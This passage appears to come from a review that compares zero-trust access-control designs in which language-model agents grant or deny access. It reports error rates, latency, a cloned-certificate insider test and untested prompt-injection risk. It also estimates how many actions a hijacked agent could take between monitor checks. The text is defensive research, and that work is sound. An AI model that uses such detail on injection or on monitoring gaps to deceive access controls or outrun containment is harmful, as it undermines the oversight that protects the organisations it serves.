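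Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 invented requests, half of them legitimate. It decided 95% correctly, allowing three of the 80 illegitimate requests and refusing five of the 80 legitimate ones. If it refused legitimate requests at the same rate in an organisation that received 10,000 of them a day, it would refuse 625 daily.

The same policies written as ordinary rules decided all 160 requests correctly. The rules took less than a millisecond on a sample request, while the agents took between 46 and 134 seconds. Roy and colleagues ran the model without a graphics processor, so better hardware would shorten these times, but even a hundredfold speedup would leave a delay of roughly 0.5 to 1.3 seconds on every request.

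Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the rules were more accurate, but argue that agents can explain their decisions, adapt to new policies without reprogramming and respond to threats that no rule describes. The last advantage would matter most, but this test could not show it because the rules already covered every request. A fairer test would include attacks that the rules miss.

In the system's "compromised insider" case, a drone asks to read data from a command server using a cloned certificate that is already active in another session. The request reaches the agents with the duplicate certificate flagged in one field and the suspected cloning in another, so they only have to act on a warning that another part of the system has already raised. The case does not test misuse by a credential's rightful holder.

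Even so, the agents disagreed. The identity agent refused the request, but the certificate agent approved it and described one existing session and one new one as acceptable. Any core agent can refuse a request, and this rule prevented a mistake here. A real insider would have one session, a genuine certificate and a healthy device, as did the legitimate requests that Roy and colleagues created.

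A language model in this position is also a new target for attackers to deceive. NIST's 2020 warning about software agents in network administration applies here, but Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection. They argue that a compromised agent could deny access but could not grant it alone. But all their agents use the same model and receive details of the same request, so wording that deceives one might deceive the others.

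*LLMAC* (2026) also leaves prompt injection to future work, and *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) excludes it, though it notes that an app could claim in its description that it always needs the user's location. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks. Its model scores the policy separately and limits how much outside evidence can change the result. In a test of authorisation decisions, the model resisted all 32 attacks for about 96% of the sources, compared with 81% for the best alternative. For the other 4%, at least one attack worked.

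Using a model more sparingly seems easier to justify. *BACGUARD* reports that its system calls a model for at most 12% of requests and handles the rest with ordinary code.

### The three designs compared

| | AEGIS | Agent-ZTA | Agentic-ZTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Files, programs, connections and data volumes | Delegation records and warnings from other monitors | Details of the request, the device's condition and existing alerts |
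| What it decides | Whether an agent has broken the limits of its task | Whether trouble with one agent should restrict others | Whether to grant or continue access |
| How it decides | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Language models, then a formula |
| Damage before containment | Anything before the next report and the response to it | Anything before a monitor reports the hijacking, plus actions in progress | Anything a wrongly approved session does before a later check ends it |
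| Evidence | 12 attack runs on real hardware, simulations and 42 harmless actions | Six cases worked by hand | 160 invented requests |

AEGIS and Agent-ZTA could work together because AEGIS produces the kind of warning that Agent-ZTA needs. The combined delay would be roughly 3.1 seconds, with half a second for detection and the 2.6 seconds that revocation took in the *Sovereign Execution Broker* prototype. An agent that takes 100 actions a second could take about 310 in that time. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the system rechecks an open session every ten minutes, so the same agent could take 60,000 actions between checks.

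The difference matters a lot when an agent copies a database one record at a time, but hardly at all when a single e-mail is enough to cause the harm.
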